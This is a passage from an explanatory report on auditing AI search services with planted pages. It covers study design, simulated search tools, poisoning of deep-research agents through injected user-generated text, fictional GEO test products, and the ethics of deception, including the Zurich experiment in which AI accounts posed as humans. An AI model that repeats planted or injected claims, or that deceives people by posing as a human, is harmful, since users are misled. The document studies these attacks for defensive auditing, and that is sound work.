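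A public plan could spoil the audit, since a search engine might index the markers or the invented claims. The auditor can register the plan under an embargo, which OSF Registries allows, or publish only a cryptographic hash of it. The hash is a short code that reveals nothing about the plan's content, but anyone can later check it against the full document.

Vaccaro quotes an objection from an economics paper by Horton and colleagues, that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that cheap experiments make it easier to keep trying until something works. The objection is even weaker for planted pages, which take weeks to prepare and index. Guerra and colleagues took theirs down after the study, so nobody can simply ask the questions again. A dishonest auditor could still run the audit first and register it later, but would have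 to lie about the dates, and the pages' publication and indexing records might expose the lie.

The data-void paper mentions no preregistration. The team discloses that it added two kinds of question after early runs showed only mild effects of tone, but before it collected the answers it analysed. The results for those questions are best treated as exploratory, that is, as suggesting an idea to test in another study.

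The plan also needs a stopping rule. If a service repeats a claim in 5 percent of its answers, an auditor who keeps asking until the claim appears has a 95 percent chance of getting a screenshot of it within 60 questions. If the auditor doesn't report the number of failed attempts, readers may mistake this rare event for the service's normal behaviour. The plan can allow for changes if it states them in advance, such as "if fewer than half the pages are in Google's index after two weeks, wait two more".

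Testing many things at once causes a similar problem. Twenty independent tests of effects that don't exist, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Guerra and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni correction for the six factors in their main analysis. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by six, the next with 0.05 divided by five, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Visibility and the kind of data void remained significant after the correction.

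Their analysis of warnings shows how the correction can change a conclusion. Four of its six factors have p-values below 0.05: the kind of data void (0.003), tone (0.006), service (0.010) and subject area (0.045). After correction, the first three remain significant but subject area does not, because its threshold is 0.05 divided by three, or about 0.017. Rankings of websites or brands involve far more comparisons than this. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* found that for most combinations of service and topic, rankings were unstable throughout the list of often-cited websites, not only near the top.

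Planning each audit carefully doesn't correct for audits that nobody publishes. A reporter usually has a story only if the planted page fools ChatGPT. Suppose that 56 reporters had each planted one of the pages in the data-void study and collected the same nine answers the study did for that page. Thirty-three would have had at least one hit, and 23 would have had none. If only the 33 published, readers would see every hoax succeed, with an average uptake of 53 percent instead of the 31 percent across all 56.

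Readers can't tell from the published successes how many attempts failed, because the 33 stories could have come from 40 attempts or 400. Medical researchers address this problem by registering clinical trials before they start, which leaves a record of trials that never report results. Newsrooms are unlikely to register their hoaxes, but a reporter can at least say how many pages they planted, how many questions they asked and whether colleagues had tried the same thing and failed.

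## Testing without publishing falsehoods

Guerra and colleagues put 56 false pages on the public web to measure how often AI search services repeat planted claims. Auditors can often avoid this. Some researchers feed invented results to a model through an imitation search tool, or alter a real page after a search has found it. Others publish fiction that is unlikely to hurt anyone, or ask about falsehoods that are already in circulation. Each method skips or holds constant part of the process that leads from a page to an answer, so its results apply only to the rest of that process.

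### An imitation search tool

A researcher who uses a model through an API can replace its search tool with one that returns whatever the researcher chooses.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) built such a tool, SearchGEO, for *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology that were likely to lead to a recommendation, and saved Google's real results for each. The tool returned these results with the top one or top three replaced by invented pages promoting a product or service. Each of 13 models got every question seven times, six times with different kinds of manipulation and once with the real results, for a total of 308 cases per model.

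On average, models recommended the promoted item in 13.4 percent of manipulated cases, ranging from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude's zero comes from 264 cases but only 44 questions. If each question counts as one trial, the true rate could be as high as about 7 percent.

The imitation tool let the team vary things an auditor can't control on the live web. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the promoted item in 39 percent of cases when one invented source supported it, 55 percent when two apparently independent sources did, and 77 percent when three did. Moving the invented sources down the list of results made no significant difference.

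The method does not test whether a real search would return the invented pages. The tool always put them in the results of the model's first search, and the team warns against reading its figures as predictions of live rates. The method also leaves out the product around the model, which can change the results. When the team ran three of the models inside OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, Gemini 3 Flash became more likely to trust a source posing as an institution (up 31.8 percentage points), while the other two became less likely to (down 11.4 and 9.1). SearchGEO's ranking of models may therefore not hold for the companies' own apps.

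A model can also score zero by rejecting everything unfamiliar. In a smaller test, the team asked about add-ons for OpenClaw with no manipulated results, and in eight of ten cases Claude answered that OpenClaw or its add-ons were not a legitimate option. It made no such mistake in 11 questions about other software, so its zero score probably doesn't come only from rejecting unfamiliar products.

*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) used only invented search results. A language model wrote one document for each search, and the researchers separately controlled whether it looked trustworthy, was relevant and was factually correct. They ran 12 search agents on 400 questions under seven combinations of these settings, for a total of 33,600 runs. Several agents answered confidently from sources with obvious warning signs. On questions about well-known facts, agents often gave the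 right answer even when every document was wrong, because the models had learned it in training. An auditor who saw only those answers might wrongly conclude that the agents had spotted the bad sources. Planted pages about invented things avoid this problem because the models can't have learned the answers in training.

### Changing a page on its way to the model

Another method runs real searches and alters only the results, before the agent reads them. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) used it in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* to test three open-source deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. They used 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a subscription or choosing antivirus software. For each agent and topic, they picked a page that the agent's searches often returned and that anyone could add to, such as a Reddit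 thread. Whenever a search returned that page, their program added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the agent's copy. The page on the web never changed, and if a search didn't return it, the agent received unaltered results.

| Agent | Search returned the page | Report named the invented item, if the page was returned | Report named the invented item, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
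| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two. With an ordinary planted page, the auditor usually sees only the last column and has to work out the others from server logs and follow-up questions.

In these runs, the agents read only the short extract that a search engine shows for each result, and the team added its text to that extract. A real contributor can't choose what Google puts there, so the middle column may be too high. The team also tested full Reddit threads with a longer passage added at the end. The agents still named the invented item in 30 to 53 percent of the reports for which they had received the altered text, though that text made up less than 4 percent of what they retrieved. Both tests assume that moderators would leave the text up, that the search engine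 would index it and that the page would keep its ranking.

The method also requires access to the search results before the model reads them. OpenAI and Google run both the search and the model on their own servers, so the team could only count the citations in the companies' deep-research reports. About 12 percent of Gemini's citations and 0.4 percent of OpenAI's went to pages that users can add to. To go further, the team would have had to plant text on live pages. It considered this unethical because the text would "pollute the public information environment". The open-source agents used GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, so their results are weak evidence of how the companies' current products would respond.

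Gemini 3 Flash's 31.4 percent, Co-STORM's 30.7 percent and the 31 percent from Guerra and colleagues' live audit are close, but they measure different things. Gemini always had the invented pages in its results. Co-STORM's figure includes questions for which its search missed the page, and the live audit's figure includes pages that no service ever found. In *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search*, Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn against ranking such rates. In one experiment they describe, manipulated text got through retrieval for 91 percent of its targets but reached the answer for only 48 percent, so a careless reader could quote either number as the success rate.

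Changing a page to help it at one stage can make it fail at another. *SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a whole search service over 171,003 real web documents. Pages rewritten to attract citations often dropped out of the search results, so the model never saw them. A test that gives the rewritten page directly to the model would miss this.

### LIVE-GEO's fictional products

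An auditor who needs a live page can fill it with harmless fiction. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* to test generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of rewriting web pages so that they do better in AI answers. Their benchmark, LIVE-GEO, is a public website with 80 fictional brands in categories nobody is likely to shop for, such as a "gas shielded fumarole station". Each brand has six versions of one product, all with the same specifications. One version has the original text, and the other five have descriptions and reviews rewritten using different GEO methods.

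The team gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the addresses of the six pages and asked them to rank the products from best to worst. It also gave the pages' text directly to GPT-4o, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a small version of Qwen, all without web access. Because both groups ranked the same products, the results can help show whether a simulated test can replace a live one.

Seven of the eight systems most often ranked texts rewritten with a method called CORE first. CORE won for 76 percent of brands on ChatGPT, 68 percent on Grok and 66 percent on Gemini. It had an advantage because it revises a text in response to a model's rankings. The team used GPT-4o's rankings first, then revised CORE's losing texts again using ChatGPT's rankings of these same products. CORE's wins on Gemini and Grok are therefore more impressive than its win on ChatGPT.

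The team compared rankings brand by brand using Spearman's correlation and averaged the results. The correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Rankings compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, same request repeated | 0.85 |
| ChatGPT, links in opposite orders | 0.74 |
| One live service and another | 0.32 to 0.48 |
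| DeepSeek given the text, and a live service | 0.32 to 0.50 |
| Kimi given the text, and a live service | 0.25 to 0.41 |
| GPT-4o given the text, and a live service | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Qwen given the text, and a live service | 0.13 to 0.20 |
| Claude given the text, and a live service | −0.31 to −0.22 |

Link order had a large effect. On ChatGPT, CORE won for 73.8 percent of brands when its link came last and 93.8 percent when it came first.

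Gemini's results are odder. CORE won for 82.5 percent of brands with the links in random order, but for only 24 percent when its link came last and 29 percent when it came first. Even if CORE had won whenever its link was in one of the four middle places, it should have won for only about 75 percent of brands with random ordering. Something else probably changed between the runs. The team repeated an identical run only on ChatGPT, so nobody knows how much Gemini's rankings vary between identical runs.

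### Can a simulation replace the live test?

The range from 0.50 down to −0.31 is not clear evidence against simulation, because the comparison changes both the model and the way it gets the text. Claude disagreed with every live service, but the team didn't test Claude's own app, which might have disagreed with them too. GPT-4o is also a much older model than the GPT-6 behind ChatGPT. The negative figures show only that one company's model is a poor substitute for another company's product.

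A simulation should be judged against the agreement among live rankings, which is itself imperfect. ChatGPT agreed with itself at 0.85, and the live services agreed with one another at no more than 0.48. DeepSeek, reading pasted text, agreed with ChatGPT at 0.50, so it predicted ChatGPT's rankings about as well as Grok did with the live pages. DeepSeek agreed with itself at only 0.37 when the team reversed the order of its list. An auditor who lists the products in different orders for the simulation and the live test could easily mistake the effect of the order for the effect of the live web.

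A fair test would give the same model the pages' text in some runs and links to them in others, in the same order and on the same days, with several repeats of each. If the results from text matched the results from links about as closely as two runs with links matched each other, the live pages would add little. LIVE-GEO doesn't include this comparison.

For now, simulation looks better for averages than for single cases. Most of the models given the text picked the same overall winner as the live services, but an auditor who had used only Claude would have picked the wrong one. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a small research model with a mock search tool and again with live search, and found similar results across six benchmarks. Live scores were moderately lower on the tests that depended most on searching, apparently because the mock tool returned more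 relevant documents. This difference matters for a planted-content audit, where the most important step is which documents the search returns.

LIVE-GEO can't fill this gap, because it didn't test whether services could find the pages by searching. Every request supplied either the six product addresses or the address of a brand page that linked to them. Each request also included an instruction to use only the information on those pages, so the services had little chance to object that the brand doesn't seem to exist. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) found the same gap across the field. The 45 studies it covered gave good evidence that changing a page can change how an answer uses it once the service has retrieved it, but no technique had a lasting effect across platforms on whether services found the page.

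Live discovery tests don't have to involve falsehoods. An auditor could leave random codes like those of Chen and colleagues for a search to find, but would need to own the site. The team could check only two of its findings, the handling of file types and the use of outdated copies, on other people's websites, where it couldn't change the pages or read the logs.

### Falsehoods already in circulation

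Auditors can test real products with falsehoods that other people have already spread. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, chose 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had pushed since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

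An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere in the text and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time. NPR also compared them with ordinary search results, which most planted-content audits don't do. The chatbots left the falsehood unchallenged less often than the pages of links did, but the AI summaries above search results left it unchallenged more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's debunked fewer than half.

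The comparison with links is a bit generous to the search engines. A page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically, so one good link was enough to pass, even if few people would click on it. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

The main weakness of testing with existing falsehoods is that the auditor doesn't control what else is on the web. All 15 stories had spread on websites and social media, and NewsGuard had written fact-checks of them. A chatbot that debunked a story may have detected that the source was poor, or it may have found a fact-check. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more errors where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The test therefore measured the services together with the work of fact-checkers.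 That combined result is what matters to users, but it doesn't show how the services handle a false claim that nobody has checked yet.

There is also no marker, so the auditor often can't tell which page an answer relied on. Scoring matters too, because a refusal to answer leaves a falsehood uncorrected but isn't uptake. In another NewsGuard audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 percent of the time, against 24 percent for ten Western ones. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap mainly to the Chinese chatbots' refusals.

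Reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about a claim just before it published a fact-check of the claim, and again afterwards. This gave the charity some control over the test, because it could choose when the correction appeared, though not when the falsehood did. In five months it recorded 39 major errors. For example, several models said an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window was real, and all of them answered correctly after the fact-check came out. Other errors persisted. Two Gemini models, for instance, still said a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission was genuine.

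Some corrections might have happened anyway, since other outlets were debunking the same claims. Full Fact could check this by delaying a random half of its articles by a day, but delaying corrections for an experiment would raise its own ethical problems. Full Fact also doesn't say how many answers it checked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into a rate. OpenAI and Google complained that Full Fact had used their APIs instead of the products most people use, and Google said that when it retested the claims, the Gemini website debunked them. The fact-checks were already online by then, so the retest doesn't show how the website would have responded before they were published.

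### When a live falsehood is still needed

An auditor who only wants to know whether a service relies on single pages can learn as much by publishing an obscure true claim as an equally believable false one, because the service can't distinguish between them. Using a false claim tells the auditor more only if a careful reader could recognize that it is false.

Even when a test requires a falsehood, an imitation search tool can show whether the model catches it. Auditors need to publish a falsehood only if they want to know whether a closed product catches a detectable one that its own search has found, and no falsehood already in circulation is suitable. Similarly, researchers who deliberately infect volunteers must first show that no safer study would answer their question.

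Even this case might be split into two safe tests. The auditor could publish harmless true pages to measure how often the service finds them, use a simulation to measure how often the model repeats false ones, and multiply the two rates. But this estimate can be too low if the pages that are easiest to find are also the ones the model trusts most. For example, half the pages might be on established sites, where the service finds 80 percent of them and repeats 80 percent of those it finds, and half on new sites, where both figures are 20 percent. True uptake would be 34 percent, but multiplying the two average rates would give 25 percent. Calculating uptake separately for each kind of site and then averaging the results fixes the error, but only if the auditor has identified the difference that matters.

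A company may filter out false or manipulative pages before the model sees them, so a harmless page is a poor test of whether Google enforces its spam policies on AI answers. Falsehoods already in circulation can test this to some extent, but the auditor usually doesn't know how many pages carried them or which ones the company filtered out.

The strongest argument for planting a live falsehood is that it tests the search, the filters and the model together. Companies such as Google and OpenAI could make this argument much weaker by letting outside auditors add test pages to private copies of their search results. The auditors could then run the same test without the public seeing the pages.

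## What audit studies of employers, landlords and platforms teach

Planting web pages is a recent form of an older practice. Since about 1970, social scientists have sent invented applicants to employers and landlords to find out whether they discriminate. These audit studies have led to long arguments, which also apply to planted pages, about what a comparison between two fakes can prove and when researchers may deceive people without their consent.

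### From matched testers to matched résumés

In a paired test, two people, called testers, apply for the same job or ask about the same flat. They differ in one trait, such as race. Researchers match them on whatever else they can, including height, age, dress and qualifications, and train them for several days to behave alike. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the method to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, who used it in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing.

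Two people are never identical, though, and a study with only a few pairs depends heavily on each pair. *Detecting Discrimination* (Heckman, 1998) lists the results of 145 paired job applications in Denver. Only the white tester got the job in seven cases and only the Black tester in 12, but ten of those 12 came from a single pair of testers. Without that pair, the count is seven to two in favour of white applicants. Answers about a single planted page have the same clustering problem. Testers also know what the study is about, so they may unintentionally behave in ways that produce the expected result.

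A correspondence study avoids both problems by sending documents instead of people. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago. They took real résumés from job websites, removed the owners' names and contact details, and replaced the schools and employers with ones in the other city. For most ads they picked two stronger and two weaker résumés. They then randomly gave one stronger and one weaker résumé distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha Washington, and gave the other two distinctively white names, such as Emily Walsh.

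Employers called back about 9.65 percent of the 2,435 résumés with white names and 6.45 percent of the 2,435 with Black names. A white name brought as many extra callbacks as about eight more years of experience. The same résumé went out sometimes with a white name and sometimes with a Black name, so differences between the résumés can't explain the gap.

The study couldn't show which employers discriminated, because about 83 percent of the advertisements produced no callback for anyone and four applications are far too few to judge one employer. To identify which companies discriminate, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. They applied to up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, with one Black and one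 white name in each pair.

Companies contacted about 25 percent of the applicants with white names and 23 percent of those with Black names. The average gap was 2.1 percentage points, but it varied widely between companies, and the worst fifth of them accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The team identified 23 companies as discriminating, using a method that keeps the expected share of false positives among them below 5 percent. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The data-void study found a similar split between Gemini and ChatGPT that was not visible in the average uptake.

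Even at this scale, single companies were hard to judge because each received fewer than 800 applications on average. If the responses were independent, one company's gap would have a standard error of about 3 points, which is more than the average gap, though comparing applications to the same job probably reduces this error somewhat. The 23 companies are therefore the clearest cases, and a company's absence from the list doesn't show that it treats applicants fairly. Ranking AI services is hard for the same reason, since a sample large enough to estimate average uptake may be much too small to identify the worst service.

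### The Heckman–Siegelman objection

In 1993 James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued that an audit can mislead even when the applicants match perfectly on paper. Employers also care about qualities a résumé doesn't show, such as reliability, and call back only applicants whose overall rating is above some threshold. If employers' guesses about those qualities vary more for one group than for the other, the groups will get different callback rates, even if the guesses are equally favourable on average and the threshold is the same for everyone.

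Suppose that guesses about groups A and B each follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. The standard deviation is 1.5 points for group A and 1 point for group B, the values Heckman used in his illustration. The callback rates then depend on how good the researchers made the résumés.

| Résumés sent | Group A called back | Group B called back |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (one point below the bar) | 25% | 16% |
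| Strong (one point above the bar) | 75% | 84% |

A weak applicant clears the bar only after an unusually favourable guess, and a strong applicant fails only after an unusually unfavourable one. Both kinds of guess are more common for group A, so a researcher who sent weak résumés would report discrimination against group B, and one who sent strong résumés would report discrimination against group A. Real discrimination against one group could also go undetected for the same reason.

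Even if the objection is right, the names did change the callback rate, because Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned them at random. The objection leaves it unclear whether employers rated Black applicants lower, which would affect real applicants too, or whether the gap depended on how strong the invented résumés happened to be.

In *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012), the economist David Neumark shows how to separate the two by sending résumés of varying quality. If employers' guesses vary more for one group, a better résumé should raise that group's callback rate by less, so researchers can estimate the relative spread of the guesses by comparing the improvement in each group. Bertrand and Mullainathan had sent stronger and weaker résumés for other reasons. The stronger ones raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white names, but only from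 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black names.

When Neumark applied his correction to their data, the estimated penalty from employers' lower valuation of Black applicants was 5 to 9 percentage points, compared with 3 points in the ordinary analysis. He concluded that the evidence of discrimination had become stronger. But the larger estimate was also much less certain. The standard error rose from less than 1 point to about 4, and in three of his four main versions the estimate was no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level. The correction also assumes that employers value a given qualification equally in both groups. If they give Black applicants less credit for the same qualifications, that can wrongly appear in the results as a difference in spread.

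*Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (Neumark and Rich, 2019) applied the correction to ten studies. The housing results held up, but just over half of the estimates from the employer studies fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. The correction adds so much uncertainty that a loss of significance is weak evidence against discrimination, but a change of sign is harder to dismiss.

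### Two planted pages that differ in too many ways

Auditors face the simpler version of this problem whenever they compare two kinds of planted page. For example, an auditor might want to know whether AI search services give more weight to a health claim when its author is a doctor. Adding a doctor's biography also lengthens the page and adds medical words, which may help a search engine match it to more questions. The page might then appear in more answers even if no model takes the author's profession into account.

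The remedies from résumé studies work here too. The control pages should have biographies of the same length, perhaps of a medical librarian, and researchers should assign biographies to pages at random, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with names on résumés. They should also invent many doctors rather than one, so they can check whether uptake depends on which doctor signs the page. If it does, something besides the profession is affecting uptake. Kline and colleagues ran a similar check. Because a name can suggest social class as well as race, they tested whether individual first names within each group affected the contact rate, and found no clear sign that they did.

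An auditor who changes several features at once, as the data-void team did to attract citations, can't tell which feature was responsible if the changed pages do better.

The Heckman–Siegelman objection also applies to AI search, because a page has to clear a bar to get into an answer. Suppose that forum posts and news articles are equally attractive to a search engine on average, but that forum posts vary more. On a crowded topic, where only an exceptionally good match gets through, more forum posts will succeed. In a data void, where only a very poor match fails, more news articles will. The figures in the table above would fit this case too, with forum posts as group A. An auditor who tested only data voids might then report that the service prefers news articles, although the result would reverse on crowded topics.

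Neumark's reply suggests testing at several levels of difficulty, for instance by planting both kinds of page on weak and strong websites and on topics with more and less competition. If one kind does better at some levels and the other does better at others, the auditor should report the results for each level separately. Where almost no page succeeds, as with the undiscovered sites in the data-void study, the auditor can't learn anything about the trait from comparing the two kinds.

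Heckman also objected that audits examine the average employer, whereas the discrimination workers face depends on the employers they end up dealing with. Companies objected to the hot-dog test on similar grounds, saying that nobody asks such questions. In both cases, an audit can measure behaviour correctly but give little evidence of how often it affects anyone.

### Algorithm audits and the place of planting

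Sandvig and colleagues proposed adapting audit studies to online platforms and described five designs. The table adds planting for comparison.

| Design | What the auditor does | What the auditor invents |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the program | Nothing |
| Noninvasive user audit | Asks users what they did and saw | Nothing |
| Scraping audit | Sends many queries and records the results | Nothing, apart from the interest in the answers |
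| Sock-puppet audit | Has programs pose as users | The users |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits real people to run the tests | Usually nothing about the people |
| Planted-content audit | Publishes a page and questions the service | The information |

Companies keep their code secret, which limits code audits, and the code alone may not show how a system will treat real data. Users are easy to survey but may not remember what they saw. The other designs observe what the system does.

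The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney carried out a scraping audit after a Google search for her own name produced an advertisement suggesting that she had an arrest record. She collected advertisements for more than 2,000 names and found that they were up to 25 percent more likely to suggest an arrest record for a Black name than for a white one, according to *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021), a review with the same title as the 2014 paper. Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020) ran a sock-puppet audit for *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, building browsing profiles that appeared to belong to people of different races and genders. The twin-account study of Google combined the crowdsourced and sock-puppet designs by using both volunteers and invented accounts.

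*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a less formal kind of audit, in which ordinary users notice an algorithm's harmful behaviour and investigate it together. The people who typed Germain's hot-dog question into Google after reading about it did something similar.

Many audits of AI search involve no planted pages. For *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions written by real people to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, then ran the cited pages through a program that detects AI-written text. The program classified about 16 percent of the distinct sources as AI-generated. That figure depends on the program's accuracy and doesn't show how much the answers relied on those pages. But it describes the web as users find it, and collecting it added no false pages.

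Planting web pages is more likely than the older designs to expose outsiders to the deception. A fake résumé goes to one employer, and nobody else has to see it. Sock puppets can leave traces that affect other users, such as clicks or ratings, but researchers can try to limit these side effects. A planted page usually has to be public so that the service can find it like any other page. Metaxa and colleagues point out that audits study the system rather than its users, and that the rare audits that experiment on users generally pay them and get their consent. A planted-content audit also studies the system, but strangers who never agreed to take part may get the invented claim in an answer.

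### How social scientists justify deception

Sandvig and colleagues write that audit studies waste people's time, including the time of people who have done nothing wrong, and often aim to show that their unwitting participants are behaving immorally or illegally. Researchers don't ask participants for consent, because an employer who knew about the test would behave differently. Social scientists still regard the method highly, mainly for four reasons.

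Audit studies place a small burden on each person. A manager who leaves a message for an invented applicant loses a few minutes. But the total burden grows with the size of the study. Bertrand and Mullainathan's applications led to about 390 callbacks, and those of Kline and colleagues led to about 20,000 contacts.

Another condition is public value. Racial discrimination in hiring does great harm and is illegal in the United States, so good evidence of it justifies wasting some of employers' time. A business professor at Columbia University ignored this condition in 2001. To study customer service, he sent New York restaurants letters falsely claiming that he had got food poisoning there. The dean called it "an egregious error in judgment", and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued for libel and emotional distress. The letters caused much more worry than a fake résumé does, in order to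 answer a much less important question.

Researchers also argue that no other method would work. Few employers would admit in a survey that they discriminate, and ordinary employment data leave out much of what employers know about applicants.

Finally, researchers can debrief people by explaining the deception afterwards. This is the weakest of the four reasons in practice, since Sandvig and colleagues found that many published audits don't mention any debriefing.

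US rules for research on people contain similar conditions. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) lists four requirements for waiving consent. The research must pose no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, the study must be impracticable without the waiver, and researchers must give participants further information afterwards where appropriate. Journalists and companies generally don't need an ethics board's approval to plant a page, but they can still check whether their study would meet these conditions.

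### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich relied on much the same reasons when they tested whether AI-written arguments could change people's minds. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. According to Sen and colleagues, the accounts posted about 1,700 AI-generated comments. Some accounts posed as rape survivors or therapists, and the comments drew on what users had shared about themselves online. Members and moderators didn't know about the experiment, and the forum's rules didn't allow undisclosed AI comments.

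The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after collecting the data. The moderators informed the members in April 2025 and complained to the university. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer condemned the experiment as morally and legally wrong and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. The researchers replied that the question was important, that telling people in advance would have ruined the test, and that a person had checked every comment before it was posted.

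The university said its ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but the advice wasn't binding. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. The researchers decided not to publish their results in a journal.

The experiment had public value, because AI systems that persuade people while posing as humans could do serious damage. The other justifications were much weaker. The harm to someone who discusses a painful subject with an invented rape survivor goes beyond a few minutes of lost time. The researchers also had alternatives. OpenAI had already compared AI arguments with human ones using archived posts from the same forum, without sending any to its members. That test can't show whether the original poster would have changed their mind, but the researchers could have asked volunteers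 to debate without telling them which opponents were AI. They debriefed members only after months of conversations with the accounts, and they couldn't reach everyone who had read the threads.

### Which justifications carry over to planted pages

Of the justifications for audit studies, public value applies most easily to AI search, because millions of people rely on it and outsiders have few ways to check it. But a study has to be good enough to produce that value. An auditor who plants five pages and reports a general rate risks exposing strangers to false claims for a number that means very little.

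The burden on the audited company is usually trivial. A few hundred questions use some of its computing power, as Metaxa and colleagues note of audits in general, and the audit may embarrass it. The burden on readers is much harder to limit. In a résumé study, researchers deceive the employers they are testing and know how many applications they have sent. A planted page may deceive people who have no connection with the company, and the auditor may never learn how many. An employer who breaks the law has a weak claim to be left alone, but readers looking for information have done nothing to justify deceiving them. A silly claim about an invented contest can probably meet the minimal-burden condition, but a believable claim about a medicine can't.

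The argument that deception is necessary applies only partly to AI search audits, because researchers can usually use simulations or harmless pages instead of publishing falsehoods on the live web. Résumé researchers rarely have an equally good substitute, because they can't put a company's hiring managers into a simulation.

Auditors can easily debrief the company, but they mostly cannot debrief people who read the planted claim. They can replace the page with an explanation, but people who saw the claim only in an AI answer may never visit the page, and AI services may keep repeating the claim from an old copy. A note on the page from the start would warn visitors, although it might also change how the service treats the claim. Auditors can at least keep the test short and avoid subjects where someone might act on the claim before it is corrected.

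The Zurich case is also a reason not to plant pages on other people's forums. A forum's members depend on one another to be honest, and its moderators have to clean up afterwards. On their own websites, auditors can correct or delete a page at any time, and they can test an AI search system without deceiving a forum's members.

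## False statements about real people

Planted pages usually make claims about invented things or people, which limits what an audit can show. A search for an invented professor returns little besides the planted page, while a search for a real one may also return a university profile, interviews and published papers that compete with it. The model's training data may also have included information about the real person, and the company may have precautions for living people that an invented name doesn't trigger. An auditor who wants to know what AI search services will repeat about real people therefore has a good reason to plant a claim about one.

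Guerra and colleagues left open whether planted claims succeed as often on topics with plenty of reliable information as on obscure ones. Uptake already varies a lot between obscure topics, so comparing them with different, well-covered topics would not separate the effect of coverage from the effect of topic. An auditor could reduce this problem by making the same claim about a well-known person and an unknown one, but the person named would be harmed if something went wrong.

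### Whose name to use

Auditors can use their own names, as Germain did. They can consent to the claim, and they know their own lives well enough to judge whether it could do damage. But this gives a sample of one, usually a journalist or academic with far more pages under their name than most people have. If the planted page is on the auditor's own website, a service may reasonably give it more weight than a stranger's page about the same person. Any article about the test also changes the information online about the auditor, which makes the test hard to repeat. The claim should be silly rather than useful, because a false qualification could mislead a client years later.

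Auditors can use a larger sample if the people in it consent. Germain's ranking included real reporters who had given permission. To estimate how often AI search repeats false claims about real people, an auditor could recruit 60 volunteers, ranging from people with a single staff page to people with a Wikipedia article, and pair each with an invented person in the same occupation. Planting the same kind of claim about both members of each pair would show how much a real web presence matters. Volunteers may be unusual, but the auditor can check for this by inviting people from a random list and comparing the web presence of those who agree and those who refuse.

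Before they agree, volunteers need to see the exact text and know that AI services may keep repeating it after the auditor deletes the page. They also need to be free to refuse, and a student or junior reporter may not feel free if the auditor is their boss. Volunteers can agree only for themselves, but an AI answer about someone else with the same name, such as a dentist two towns away, may also use the planted page.

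Praise for a consenting person can also affect people who haven't consented. Calling a consenting surgeon the safest in Leeds implies that the city's other surgeons are less safe, and a patient might choose a surgeon on that basis. Germain's ranking avoided this problem because it was about eating hot dogs, which nobody's career depends on. A claim that doesn't rank anyone, such as that the surgeon owns 11 accordions, carries even less risk.

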